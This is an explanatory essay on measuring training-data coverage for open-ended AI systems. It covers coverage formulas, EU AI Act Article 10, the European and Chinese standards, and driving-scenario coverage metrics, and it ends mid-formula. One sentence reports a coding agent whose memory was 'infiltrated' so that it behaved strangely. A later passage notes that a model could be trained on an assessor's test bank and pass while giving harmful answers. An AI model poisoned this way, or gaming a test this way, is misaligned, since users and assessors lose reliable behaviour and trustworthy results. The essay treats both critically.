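# Can Training Data Coverage Be Meaningfully Specified for Open-Ended AI Systems?

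## What does it mean for training data to cover a situation?

Training data coverage is the extent to which the examples a machine-learning system learns from include the situations it will later encounter. Because the system's behaviour comes from these examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote, its developer can only point to the data, not to a line of code that handles a damaged parcel or a child on the road. Lawmakers, standards bodies and safety engineers therefore ask for data that are complete or representative.

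A coverage figure depends on a dataset, on a reference domain (the stated set of situations against which someone counts) and on a rule for when a situation has enough examples. Coverage is the share of the reference domain that passes the rule. Suppose someone divides the domain into a finite set $R$ of cells, each cell being one combination of values, such as one type of request in one language. Write $n_D(r)$ for the number of examples in dataset $D$ that fall into cell $r$, and $\tau$ for the smallest number that counts as enough. Then

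$$\text{coverage}(D, R, \tau) = \frac{|\{r \in R : n_D(r) \ge \tau\}|}{|R|}$$

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) sets up the problem in nearly this way for tables of records, but uses "coverage" to mean the count in each cell. It takes the threshold as an input and mentions a statistical rule of thumb of about 30 examples.

An invented case shows how much each ingredient matters. A shop trains an assistant on 1,193 past conversations about refunds. It expects three types of request in four languages, hence 12 cells:

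| | English | Spanish | Polish | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged item | 400 | 120 | 35 | 12 |
| Late delivery | 300 | 90 | 32 | 8 |
| Duplicate charge | 150 | 40 | 6 | 0 |

With a threshold of 30, eight cells pass and coverage is 67%. Coverage is 92% with a threshold of one and 33% with a threshold of 100. A rule can also give partial credit. In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) score each type of driving scene as $\min(n, c)/n$, where $c$ is the number of times the scene occurs in the data and $n$ is the number they want. Averaging this score over the shop's cells with $n = 30$ gives 74%. Braat and colleagues set $n$ to the mean count across their scene types, which spreads the scores between zero and one. This is convenient for comparing datasets, but it doesn't show that a driving system needs that many examples.

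With the threshold still at 30, coverage also depends on the data and the domain. Adding 850 English conversations, distributed as before, would leave coverage at 67%, while adding 94 conversations in the four thin cells would raise it to 100%. With the original data, coverage would rise to 89% if the shop stopped serving Turkish speakers. If the domain instead distinguished requests made before the refund deadline from those made after it, there would be 24 cells, and coverage would fall to 33% if all 1,193 conversations predated the deadline.

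Coverage therefore depends heavily on who defines the domain. Asudeh and colleagues want a human expert to choose the attributes, rule out impossible combinations and decide which gaps matter. Checking attributes one at a time can miss gaps. In a set of 6,889 criminal records, they examined sex, age, race and marital status, and required at least ten records for each value or combination. Every individual value met the threshold, but they found 65 separate gaps among the combinations, 19 of them in pairs of values. One such pair, widowed and Hispanic, had only two records.

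### Completeness and representativeness

A dataset is complete if it includes every cell of the reference domain, and representative if its proportions match those met in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the two properties in its concept paper on machine learning. EASA defines completeness as "sufficiently" covering the whole operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is designed to operate), and the applicant's own data requirements determine what is sufficient. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) treat the two as complementary parts of any coverage demonstration and point out that existing guidance does not specify how to quantify either.

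Usage varies a good deal outside aviation. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) likens coverage to Noah's Ark, in that the sample should include the variety of the population, whatever the proportions. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024) uses "domain completeness" to mean both that every class is present and that the proportions are correct. Anyone comparing two coverage claims has to check which property each one refers to.

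The shop's data can be representative without being complete, and vice versa. If customers write in roughly the proportions of the table, the dataset is representative, but four cells still have fewer than 30 conversations. If the shop instead collects exactly 30 conversations per cell, the dataset is complete, but a quarter of it is in Turkish even though fewer than 2% of customers write in that language.

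Representativeness and coverage differ most for rare and dangerous cases. If a situation makes up a share $p$ of all traffic, a representative sample needs about $\tau/p$ examples in total to reach the threshold of $\tau$ examples of that situation. For example, if one refund request in 10,000 comes from a thief using a stolen account, the shop would need about 300,000 conversations to expect 30 such cases. To avoid needing so much data, developers deliberately add rare events, which makes the data less representative. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows this for both training and test data if the developer justifies the trade-off.

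Sometimes a larger sample would not help at all. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners, one of whom analyses crash data from vehicle fleets. The most violent crashes destroy the recording hardware, so they never enter the dataset. A team can study 10,000 crashes and, by this practitioner's figures, be missing the worst 10%, which account for 95% of the fatal accidents. (The figures come from one interview, but the mechanism is plausible enough.)

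Representativeness and completeness also require different knowledge. Showing that data is representative requires the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that no one can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. Showing that data is complete does not require the distribution, but it does require a list of the situations the data should cover.

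### Training data, test data and behaviour

Coverage can be calculated in the same way for test data, and the two are easy to confuse. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool for labelling driving footage, defines coverage over the scenarios that a system has "experienced or been validated against", which includes both kinds of data. EASA distinguishes training data, which establish the model's behaviour, from test data, which are used to measure it and, in safety-related applications, share no data points with the training data.

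Training data and test data support different conclusions. If the training data includes 400 English conversations about damaged items, the shop has a reason to expect good answers, but it hasn't measured how good they are. If the assistant handles 48 of 50 test conversations in Turkish well, the shop has measured its performance in Turkish, even if the training data contained none.

Training coverage also doesn't settle whether the system behaves correctly. Using the same criminal records, Asudeh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict re-offending. They held back 20 Hispanic women as a test group and put 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 other Hispanic women into the training data. Overall accuracy stayed at 76%. Accuracy for the test group was below 50% when the training data contained no Hispanic women, and it improved as the researchers added them, more slowly after about 40. With only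 20 people in the test group, each person changes the accuracy by five points, so this trend is approximate. I think their next comparison is more informative because it holds coverage at zero. When they removed women of "other races" from the training data, accuracy for those women was 39%. When they removed men of "other races", accuracy for those men was 59%. Asudeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the men's greater similarity to the people who remained.

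Braat and colleagues looked for a link between coverage and performance in driving. They trained a trajectory planner, the component that decides a car's path, on data from Singapore and tested it in Boston. They scored each Boston scene by how well the Singapore data covered it, with a discount for complexity. Higher scores went with smaller errors, but the correlations were only about −0.1, so the score accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in error. The planner sometimes did well in unfamiliar scenes, and the scene descriptions may have omitted things that affected its performance. This result, from one planner and one coarse set of descriptions, does not show that coverage is unimportant, but it is reason enough not to accept a coverage figure in place of a test result.

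### The several datasets behind a language model

"The training data" has an obvious meaning for the refund assistant, but a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from several datasets with different purposes. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour with examples of instructions and good responses, and with feedback on its answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a separate reward model learns from human rankings and then scores the language model's answers.

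Agents, models that act over many steps through tools such as a browser or a payment system, also train in practice environments. *SENTINEL* (2026) explains that in these environments the model makes tool calls in working software, observes the results, and receives a reward for making progress or finishing the task.

Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the relative sizes of the training stages. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts its data at 5.93 trillion tokens for pre-training, 150 billion for an intermediate stage and 45 billion for post-training, so post-training accounts for under 1% of the total. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes most of the intermediate stage as 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen particular abilities, with a filter to keep out evaluation data. *Alignment Pretraining*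 (2026), which reused the post-training recipe, reports that the recipe includes 2.1 million example responses and 150,000 pairs of better and worse responses. About 228,000 of the examples concern tool use, but that count is by source dataset and doesn't show how many examples contain a tool call that fails.

Whether Olmo 3's training data cover a refund dispute in Polish depends on which stage of training one counts. Such a dispute very probably appears somewhere in the six trillion tokens of pretraining text, perhaps as a complaint on a forum, but it may not appear among the examples of how an assistant should respond to one.

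A later training stage also cannot always make up for what an earlier one lacked. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model first trained on difficult reasoning problems without tool-use data. After this model and one from Alibaba's Qwen family received the same introductory agent training, it did substantially worse than the Qwen model on most agent benchmarks. Adding tool-use data to the earlier stage narrowed the gap substantially.

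Practice environments make it even harder to say what the dataset is. *EnvSched* (2026) lists published collections of 85, 191 and 1,000 environments, but two environments may exercise much the same skills. In *EnvFactory* (2026), moving from 50 to 75 environments improved performance more than moving from 75 to 85. The researchers suspect overlap among the later environments, but a smaller gain is unsurprising because the second step added only ten environments, compared with 25 in the first. *Rufus-Air* (2026) started with 10,000 tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments and kept about 2,000 tasks, partly by dropping those that the model already solved reliably or never solved, so the selection depended on the model being trained. The model's own attempts are also training material, so an auditor would have to say whether to count environments, tasks or attempts.

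### Open-ended systems

A system is open-ended when its developer has not specified the range of its inputs and tasks in advance. Chess is not open-ended, even though it has more positions than anyone could store, because its rules determine which positions are possible. A refund assistant with only twelve buttons is also closed. Adding a text box would make it open-ended, because customers could then ask about consumer law, switch languages mid-sentence or paste in a letter from a bank.

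A chatbot's possible inputs form a definite set, namely every string of tokens up to some maximum length, but that set is useless for counting coverage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ strings of just ten tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and any dataset covers practically none of them. To get a usable reference domain, someone has to divide the inputs into kinds of situation that call for different behaviour. The problem also affects systems with a narrow purpose. EASA concedes that even for these, it is impossible to codify every background that may appear in a camera image.

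With agents, the prompt is only part of the situation. The refund assistant might look up orders, with four possible outcomes for each lookup: a matching record, no record, a contradictory record or a timeout. One lookup would turn the 12 cells into 48. Ten in a row would turn them into $12 \times 4^{10}$, about 12.6 million, without counting differences in what the assistant did between lookups. The assistant might also exchange messages with a courier company's agent, which may be mistaken or trying to avoid paying.

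The situation also includes what an agent has stored from earlier work. One architect told Gopinath and colleagues about a coding agent whose memory had become "infiltrated". It responded strangely until someone cleared the memory and reloaded the code. Only three of the 16 interviewees discussed agent memory in depth, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common such faults are. But a developer who defined situations by the user's requests alone would have put the agent's normal and strange responses in the same cell.

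Because Braat and colleagues had a list of nine driving patterns, they could count the snapshots it missed. About 7,000 of some 250,000 matched none of the patterns, including one of a car in what looks like a car park. The developer of a general chatbot or agent cannot yet make that count, because nobody has written down the reference domain $R$, and without it the coverage formula has no denominator.

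## What do laws and standards ask of training data?

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law that requires training data to be representative and complete. Whether data meets this requirement depends on the purpose that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) has stated for the system. The Act does not list situations that the data must include, so in effect the provider defines the reference domain.

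This requirement appears in Article 10 and applies only to high-risk systems. These are systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and systems in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The shop's refund assistant would probably be neither. But if another company sold a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs in Poland, Article 10 would apply to the tool's data because the tool is used for recruitment.

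### The qualifiers in Article 10

Paragraph 3 of the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data for training, validation and testing to be "relevant" and "sufficiently representative". The data must also be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", and all of this applies "in view of the intended purpose". The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, required data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, without these qualifications.

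Relevance is the only requirement without a qualifier of its own. Applications for office jobs in Madrid would be hard to defend as training data for the warehouse tool.

Article 10 sets no number for "sufficiently". If 4% of applicants are over 60 but only 2% of the training records come from people that age, the provider and a regulator could disagree about whether this is sufficient, and Article 10 would not settle it. The next sentence of paragraph 3 is a little more specific, requiring "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The provider therefore has to look at groups, but counting people by ethnicity or disability means processing sensitive personal data. Paragraph 5 allowed this under strict conditions for detecting and correcting bias, until the 2026 amendments to the Act deleted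 the paragraph and moved the permission to a new Article 4a.

The phrase "to the best extent possible" makes completeness depend on effort. The warehouse company may know how well its clients' past employees performed, but nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed, so the company could do everything possible and still have no outcomes for them. Article 10 also doesn't say whether cost limits what is possible. The Commission's summary at the top of the page, which isn't legally binding, describes the data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors" and doesn't mention completeness.

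The intended purpose supplies a reference domain. The Act defines this purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Paragraph 4 adds that the data must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the purpose requires. For the warehouse tool, the geographical setting might mean Polish school qualifications, and the behavioural setting might include how applicants write about manual work. These four adjectives are the closest Article 10 comes to naming the dimensions of a domain. The provider must still choose the values along each dimension and decide which combinations matter.

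A provider can therefore improve its coverage by narrowing the stated purpose, just as the shop could by no longer serving Turkish speakers. This can be honest, since stating a narrow purpose also shows customers where not to use the tool. But it leaves a gap, because Article 9 requires the provider to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse in its risk assessment, while Article 10 measures the data against the intended purpose alone. If clients predictably start using the tool to rank office staff, the provider has to consider the risk, but its data don't have to be complete for office staff.

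A very broad purpose has the opposite problem. An auditor can divide a purpose like "ranks applicants for warehouse jobs in Poland" into cells, but not one like "helps the personnel department with any task", for which it is unclear what complete data would be.

Article 10(2) requires data governance practices that could produce much of the evidence for a coverage claim. The provider must state its assumptions about what the data measure and represent (point d), assess the quantity and suitability of the data it needs (point e), and identify relevant gaps and ways to address them (point h). Together, these practices could describe the domain, how much data is enough, and which cells fall short.

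Point (h) covers only gaps that "prevent compliance with this Regulation". Whether a gap prevents compliance depends on whether the data are sufficient, which the provider judges first. If a provider decides that having 2% of records from people over 60 is sufficient, it has no gap to report. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities access to the datasets behind high-risk systems where they need it, so they could challenge that judgement, but they would have to set their own threshold for sufficiency.

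### The European dataset standard

The EU normally leaves such details to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. These standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the parts of the law they cover. If a harmonised standard specified how to measure whether training data is sufficiently representative, most providers would probably use that measure.

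JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is drafting a standard under the number prEN 18284. According to *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the project's entry at the German standards body DIN, it will define metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. These correspond closely to the four properties in Article 10(3). It is hard to see how the standard could contain specific thresholds, because it covers any kind of data and any AI technology, and knowing how many X-rays are enough for one system tells you little about how many job applications are enough for another.

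James Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible for the draft, outlined it as it stood in June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (2025). He listed sections on governance, raw data, annotations, release, maintenance and the use of datasets in AI. None of the headings mentioned completeness or representativeness, although the metrics could appear in any of these sections. The section on use emphasised the "semantic independence" of test data. This presumably means that a test question shouldn't be a reworded training example, which is stricter than requiring that the training and test sets share no data points.

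Davenport also explained why the group was not standardising paragraph 5, which conditionally permits the processing of sensitive data. The paragraph was not a requirement, and the committee lacked prior art and specific knowledge. He asked how anyone could standardise "strictly necessary". "Sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible" present the same difficulty, but they qualify a requirement, so the group can't set them aside on the same grounds.

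The standards are very late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). In October 2025 the bodies gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small drafting group, aiming to finish by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS reports that these drafts deal with trustworthiness, datasets and bias.

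The faster procedure may affect the standards' content. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that people who don't belong to a national standards body can still comment during a public enquiry. But under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two organisations can skip the final vote if the enquiry is positive and leave the comments for the next version. An objection to how the draft measures completeness might therefore not change the first edition.

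In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, still listed the dataset standard as under development. By October, the only published harmonised standard for the Act concerned quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how the standards are made. This matters because the committee may end up deciding what "sufficiently" means in practice.

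An international standard may fill part of the gap. Yicai's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考*, a Chinese news item from 26 November 2026, reported that European bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, which describes a process for managing the quality of training data. The item does not describe it as a harmonised standard under the AI Act, and only harmonised standards bring the presumption of compliance.

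Article 10 does not apply yet. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, explains that the 2026 amendments delayed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 10. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The late standards were one reason for the delay.

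### General-purpose models

The Act treats a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, differently from a system with a stated purpose. Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) has required providers of these models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. They don't have to show that this content is complete or representative, and both terms would be hard to define for a model without an intended purpose.

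In July 2025 the Commission published a template for the summary, which providers use to report the types of content, the languages, the latest date of collection and the approximate amount of data. They also name the large public datasets they used and the domains from which they scraped the most content (the top 10% by volume, with a lighter rule for smaller companies). Finally, they describe licensed, user and synthetic data, and explain how they handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content.

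Some of this is relevant to coverage, but only loosely. A summary that doesn't mention Polish would be a warning to anyone building a Polish product. One that lists Polish and a large consumer forum would suggest that the training data includes Polish refund disputes, but wouldn't show how many. The size bands are also very wide: the middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training data would share a band with a corpus a thousand times smaller.

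The template is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests exercise their rights. A list of web domains helps rights holders see where text came from, but it is a poor guide to the situations the text describes, which is what someone assessing coverage needs to know. Providers must also keep more detailed documentation for the EU's AI Office, including the number of data points and their scope and main characteristics. They still don't have to count the data against a list of uses, and the public doesn't see this documentation.

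No harmonised standard is likely to add such a count soon. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026. The Commission instead points providers to a code of practice, which does not carry the presumption of compliance.

### A general-purpose model inside a high-risk system

Suppose the warehouse tool is a general-purpose language model with instructions for ranking applications. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on the Act that a model becomes part of an AI system once someone adds components such as a user interface. The same rules apply to agents, which must meet the high-risk requirements if they qualify as high-risk. The company selling the tool must therefore comply with Article 10, even though another company trained the model and holds the training data.

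It is less clear which data Article 10 then covers. Paragraph 1 applies to systems that use "techniques involving the training of AI models with data". A language model is built with such techniques, so on a broad reading the pre-training corpus has to be relevant, representative and complete for ranking warehouse applicants. Under paragraph 6, systems developed without such techniques have to meet the requirements only for their test data. On a narrow reading, a company that wrote instructions but did no training comes under paragraph 6. If it fine-tuned the model on past applications, those applications would count as training data under either reading.

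Under the broad reading, the company would have to show something it probably can't. Article 53(1)(b) requires the model's provider to give companies building on the model some documentation, including the type and origin of the data and how the provider curated them, but not the number of examples for each kind of application. Paragraph 3 helps a little by allowing datasets to meet the criteria in combination, so good fine-tuning data might compensate for unknown pre-training data. The narrow reading is much easier to apply, but it would remove scrutiny of the training data for the systems whose training data are hardest to inspect, and the case for the tool would rest on test results.

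Unlike the general-purpose model, the tool has a stated domain, so its provider can divide warehouse applications into cells and count the test data in each. Building an agent for any office task doesn't help in this way, because adding an interface to the model doesn't narrow its purpose.

### A rule with quotas

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, does set numerical requirements. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies mainly to public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard lists 31 types of safety risk, including incitement to violence, age discrimination and breaches of privacy. For these risks, it sets minimum numbers of test questions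 and of keywords for spotting harmful content, including at least 200 keywords for each of eight political and social risks and 100 for each of nine discrimination risks. It sets no minimum number of training examples for these risks, and its main numbers for training data limit harmful content.

| Material | Requirement | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Questions testing generated content | At least 2,000 in total | Test |
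| Questions for each of 17 political, social and discrimination risks | At least 50 | Test |
| Questions for each of the other 14 risks | At least 20 | Test |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, with 20 for each of the 17 risks | Test |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, with 20 for each listed topic | Test |
| Illegal or "unhealthy" content in a data source | At most 5% | Training |
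| Manual sample of at least 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% free of such content | Training |

The quotas and the sampling method are in an appendix marked "for reference", while the 5% limit is in the main text. CSET also questions in its introduction how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the competition among Chinese developers.

The standard's closest thing to a coverage requirement for training data is its call for several sources for each language and each type of data. It doesn't specify how many sources or how much data from each. It also recommends that the rules for people labelling safety data cover all 31 risks, but this is optional in the assessment. Even a company that wrote a rule for every risk could have no training examples for some of them.

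Even for test data, the quotas guarantee only limited coverage. The minimums for individual risks add up to 1,130 questions, so a company can choose the subjects of the other 870. The questions must cover every language the service supports, but there is no minimum for each risk in each language. A company could test a bilingual service for age discrimination with 49 questions in Chinese and one in English. Four of the 31 risks are catch-alls such as "other types of discriminatory content", which make the list formally exhaustive but don't specify what to test.

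The pass mark is also an overall rate. An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. If 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 cover one risk, a sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model could give a harmful answer to every sampled question on four such risks and still pass if it answered everything else safely.

Another weakness is that the standard suggests using a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then retesting it. If a company did this with the bank that the assessor samples from, a high score might show only that the model had learned those questions.

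Still, the standard shows that a regulator can set a countable requirement for an open-ended system by listing harmful outputs instead of situations where users might ask for help. The list can stay short because many different requests lead to the same harm, but for the same reason it is a poor measure of ordinary competence. For example, gross inaccuracy in sensitive services, including medical information, is one of the 31 risks, and the standard requires only 20 questions for it.

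An inspector can check fairly quickly whether a company has 50 questions about age discrimination, and two inspectors should get the same answer. For the warehouse tool, an inspector could ask for the stated purpose, the assumptions about the data and the list of gaps, which are all closer to what matters to the applicants. Two inspectors could still disagree about whether the data were sufficient unless the provider had written down its cells and thresholds. Article 10 doesn't require this. The United Nations rules on automated driving, the road-vehicle standard ISO/PAS 8800 and EASA's aviation guidance do at least expect a written description of the operating conditions.

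## How does autonomous driving define the situations to be covered?

Engineers of automated cars begin by writing down the car's operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions under which a driving system or feature is "specifically designed to function" (quoted in de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, 2024). These conditions can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. The term and its definition come from J3016, in which the engineering association SAE International defines the vocabulary of driving automation.

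ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, groups the attributes of an ODD under three headings. Scenery means the road and its surroundings, including junctions and roadworks. Environment means weather and light. The third heading is for moving objects, both other road users and the car itself. A short ODD for an invented robotaxi service might look like this:

| Heading | Attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
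|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Roads | Mapped freeways and their ramps | All other roads |
| Scenery | Roadworks | Open lanes beside the works | Closed lanes and ramps |
| Environment | Weather | Dry, or rain up to 5 mm per hour | Heavier rain, snow, flooding |
| Environment | Light | Day and night | None |
| Moving objects | Other traffic | Cars, lorries, motorcycles | People on foot |
| Moving objects | Own speed | Up to 105 km/h | Anything faster |

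The right-hand column matters for the training data too. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, explains that a developer has to show that the car drives safely inside the ODD, and also that it detects when the conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state or hands control to a human driver. The robotaxi should never drive down a closed ramp, but it has to recognise one, so its developer needs examples of closed ramps. The reference domain for the training data is therefore wider than the ODD.

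Published taxonomies help engineers avoid leaving things out. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) based one on more than 50 sources. Another, from the University of Waterloo, divides atmospheric conditions alone into temperature, visibility, wind, clouds, precipitation and anything else that obscures the view. A third, which Hawkins also recommends, includes rare elements that still belong in the domain, such as toll booths and police traffic stops. Hawkins notes that these lists overlap substantially, which is reassuring, but that none guarantees completeness. A very detailed ODD also becomes too large to work with, so Hawkins suggests starting with a coarse description and refining the parts that turn out to affect the car.

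### From the domain to a single test

An ODD lists conditions but doesn't describe what happens in them. Engineers use scenarios to describe how situations unfold over time, usually at three levels of detail. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) calls these levels functional, logical and concrete.

A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "another car cuts in ahead". De Gelder and colleagues call this a scenario category. Engineers turn it into a logical scenario by giving each quantity a range. The robotaxi might be travelling at 80 to 105 km/h when a car up to 30 km/h slower cuts in 10 to 60 metres ahead. A concrete scenario has one value from each range, for example a robotaxi doing 100 km/h, a gap of 20 metres and another car doing 82 km/h. The robotaxi would close the gap at 5 metres per second and have four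 seconds to react before a collision. A test team can run this scenario in a simulator or on a track.

The ranges contain infinitely many concrete scenarios, so nobody can test them all. Dividing each of the three ranges into five parts gives 125 cells, and adding four kinds of weather and two of light raises that to 1,000. If the domain is small enough, a team can count every cell. According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, driving teams mostly argue that they have covered each factor separately, or combinations of two or three. As with the criminal records in Asudeh and colleagues' work, this can miss gaps in larger combinations, such as cut-ins on rainy nights.

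To avoid listing combinations, Mühlenstädt and Bause turn each traffic scene into a graph, in which the nodes are road users and the links show who is leading, following, beside or facing whom. Software can match these graphs to a set of typical arrangements or look for scenes that resemble no others. The method works with any number of vehicles, but it captures only what engineers put into the graph. For example, a lane temporarily closed with cones would look like any other lane unless the engineers added the closure.

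### Coverage of the domain and coverage of the recordings

De Gelder and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, propose ways to measure whether the recorded scenarios cover the ODD and whether the catalogue of scenario categories describes everything in the recordings.

For the ODD, they attach tags to each recorded scenario, such as "rain" or "vehicle in the left lane". Write $L$ for the set of tags, $C$ for the set of categories, $N(l,c)$ for the number of recorded scenarios of category $c$ with tag $l$, and $n$ for the number wanted. Tag-based coverage, from which Braat and colleagues adapted their partial-credit score, is

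$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{tag}}(n) = \frac{1}{n\,|L|\,|C|}\sum_{l \in L}\sum_{c \in C}\min(n, N(l,c))$$

Suppose the robotaxi company has these recordings and wants ten of each kind:

| | Cut-in | Following a vehicle | Merging from a ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 14 | 25 | 3 |
| Night | 8 | 10 | 0 |

No cell can contribute more than ten, so the sum is 10 + 10 + 3 + 8 + 10 + 0 = 41 out of a possible 60, and coverage is 68%. The company can see that it needs more examples of merging, especially at night.

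This calculation takes the three categories for granted. If the company never thought of lane closures, the table has no column for them, and coverage could reach 100% without a single closure in the data. The other question helps here because it starts from the recordings. Let $T$ be the set of recorded moments and $M(t)$ the number of catalogued scenarios taking place at moment $t$. Time-based coverage is

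$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{time}}(n) = \frac{1}{n\,|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\min(n, M(t))$$

With $n = 1$, this is the share of moments that at least one category describes. Suppose the company examines 1,000 seconds of driving and finds that its three categories describe 800 of them, so coverage is 80%. An engineer watches the other 200 seconds and finds that the road ahead is empty in 180 of them. In the remaining 20, the car is passing between cones on an otherwise empty road, a situation that was missing from the catalogue.

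But the measure can also hide a missing category. Adding a category for cones would raise coverage to only 82%, while adding "no vehicle ahead" would raise it to 100%, because that category also describes the 20 seconds among the cones. If the car had been following another vehicle between the cones, those seconds would have counted as described from the start. The benefit comes from examining the undescribed moments, and high coverage does not justify ending the search for missing categories.

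De Gelder and colleagues tried the measures on highD, a public dataset of more than 40,000 km of driving that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles as the automated car and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. Each of their 18 tags appeared at least ten times in every category, so tag-based coverage was 100% at $n = 10$. Yet the ten categories described only about 75% of the moments. Adding a category for when the automated car has no vehicle ahead brought time-based coverage to 100%. That result follows partly from logic, since a car either has a vehicle ahead or it doesn't. De Gelder and colleagues warn that a category as broad as "driving on motorway" could produce a perfect score.

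They also measure coverage by vehicle instead of by moment, as the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in some catalogued scenario. High coverage is harder to reach this way. Coverage was 100% when they counted only vehicles ahead in the same lane and within ten metres, but it fell substantially when they included neighbouring lanes or the traffic behind. Vehicles two lanes away had no main part in any category.

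The two kinds of coverage conflict, because a longer catalogue describes more of the recordings, but some of its categories will be rare and lower the tag-based score. False detections in automatic labelling can also make an undescribed moment look described. Neither measure can reveal a situation that is missing from both the catalogue and the recordings. Estimating how often such situations will occur is a separate statistical problem.

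A developer can also use someone else's catalogue. Yildiz and colleagues used 95 types of conflict from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary drivers, to check which risky interactions were missing from driving footage. They had people label scenes of about ten seconds, trained a model to label more, and then trained a smaller model to do this with less computation, using data the car already produces. An outside catalogue makes it harder for a developer to leave out awkward cases. But this one lists ways of crashing or nearly crashing, so a car that drives smoothly down a closed lane may not match any of the 95 types.

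### Do the proportions match the road?

Coverage measures don't show whether the data are representative. Checking this requires comparing the data with the conditions the car will actually meet, which ISO 34503 calls the target operational domain. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir et al., November 2025) proposes a way to make this comparison when observations of the road are limited.

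Their method is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a prior estimate and updates it with observations. Let $y_r$ be the share of driving that experts expect in cell $r$, and $c_r$ the number of times that cell occurs in $n$ observations. The updated estimate is

$$\hat{\theta}_r = \frac{n_0\,y_r + c_r}{n_0 + n}$$

where $n_0$ expresses how much the experts' estimate should count, as if it were worth $n_0$ observations. Because nobody knows the right $n_0$, they try a range of values and report a range of results. They then compare the estimate with the dataset's proportions $\pi_r$, using half the sum of the absolute differences:

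$$D(\pi, \hat{\theta}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_r |\pi_r - \hat{\theta}_r|$$

A distance of 0 means identical proportions, and 1 means no overlap at all.

They demonstrated the method on 1,600 synthetic scenarios in 32 cells, one for each combination of two values for weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. They deliberately included extra scenarios with bad weather, night driving and other difficult conditions. With $n_0$ between 5 and 20, the distance was between 0.0011 and 0.0045, and they concluded that the scenarios were highly representative.

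This conclusion is doubtful, because the example seems to use the same 1,600 counts both as the dataset and as the observations of the road. In that case $\pi_r = c_r/n$, and the formula reduces to

$$D(\pi, \hat{\theta}) = \frac{n_0}{n_0 + n}\,D(\pi, y)$$

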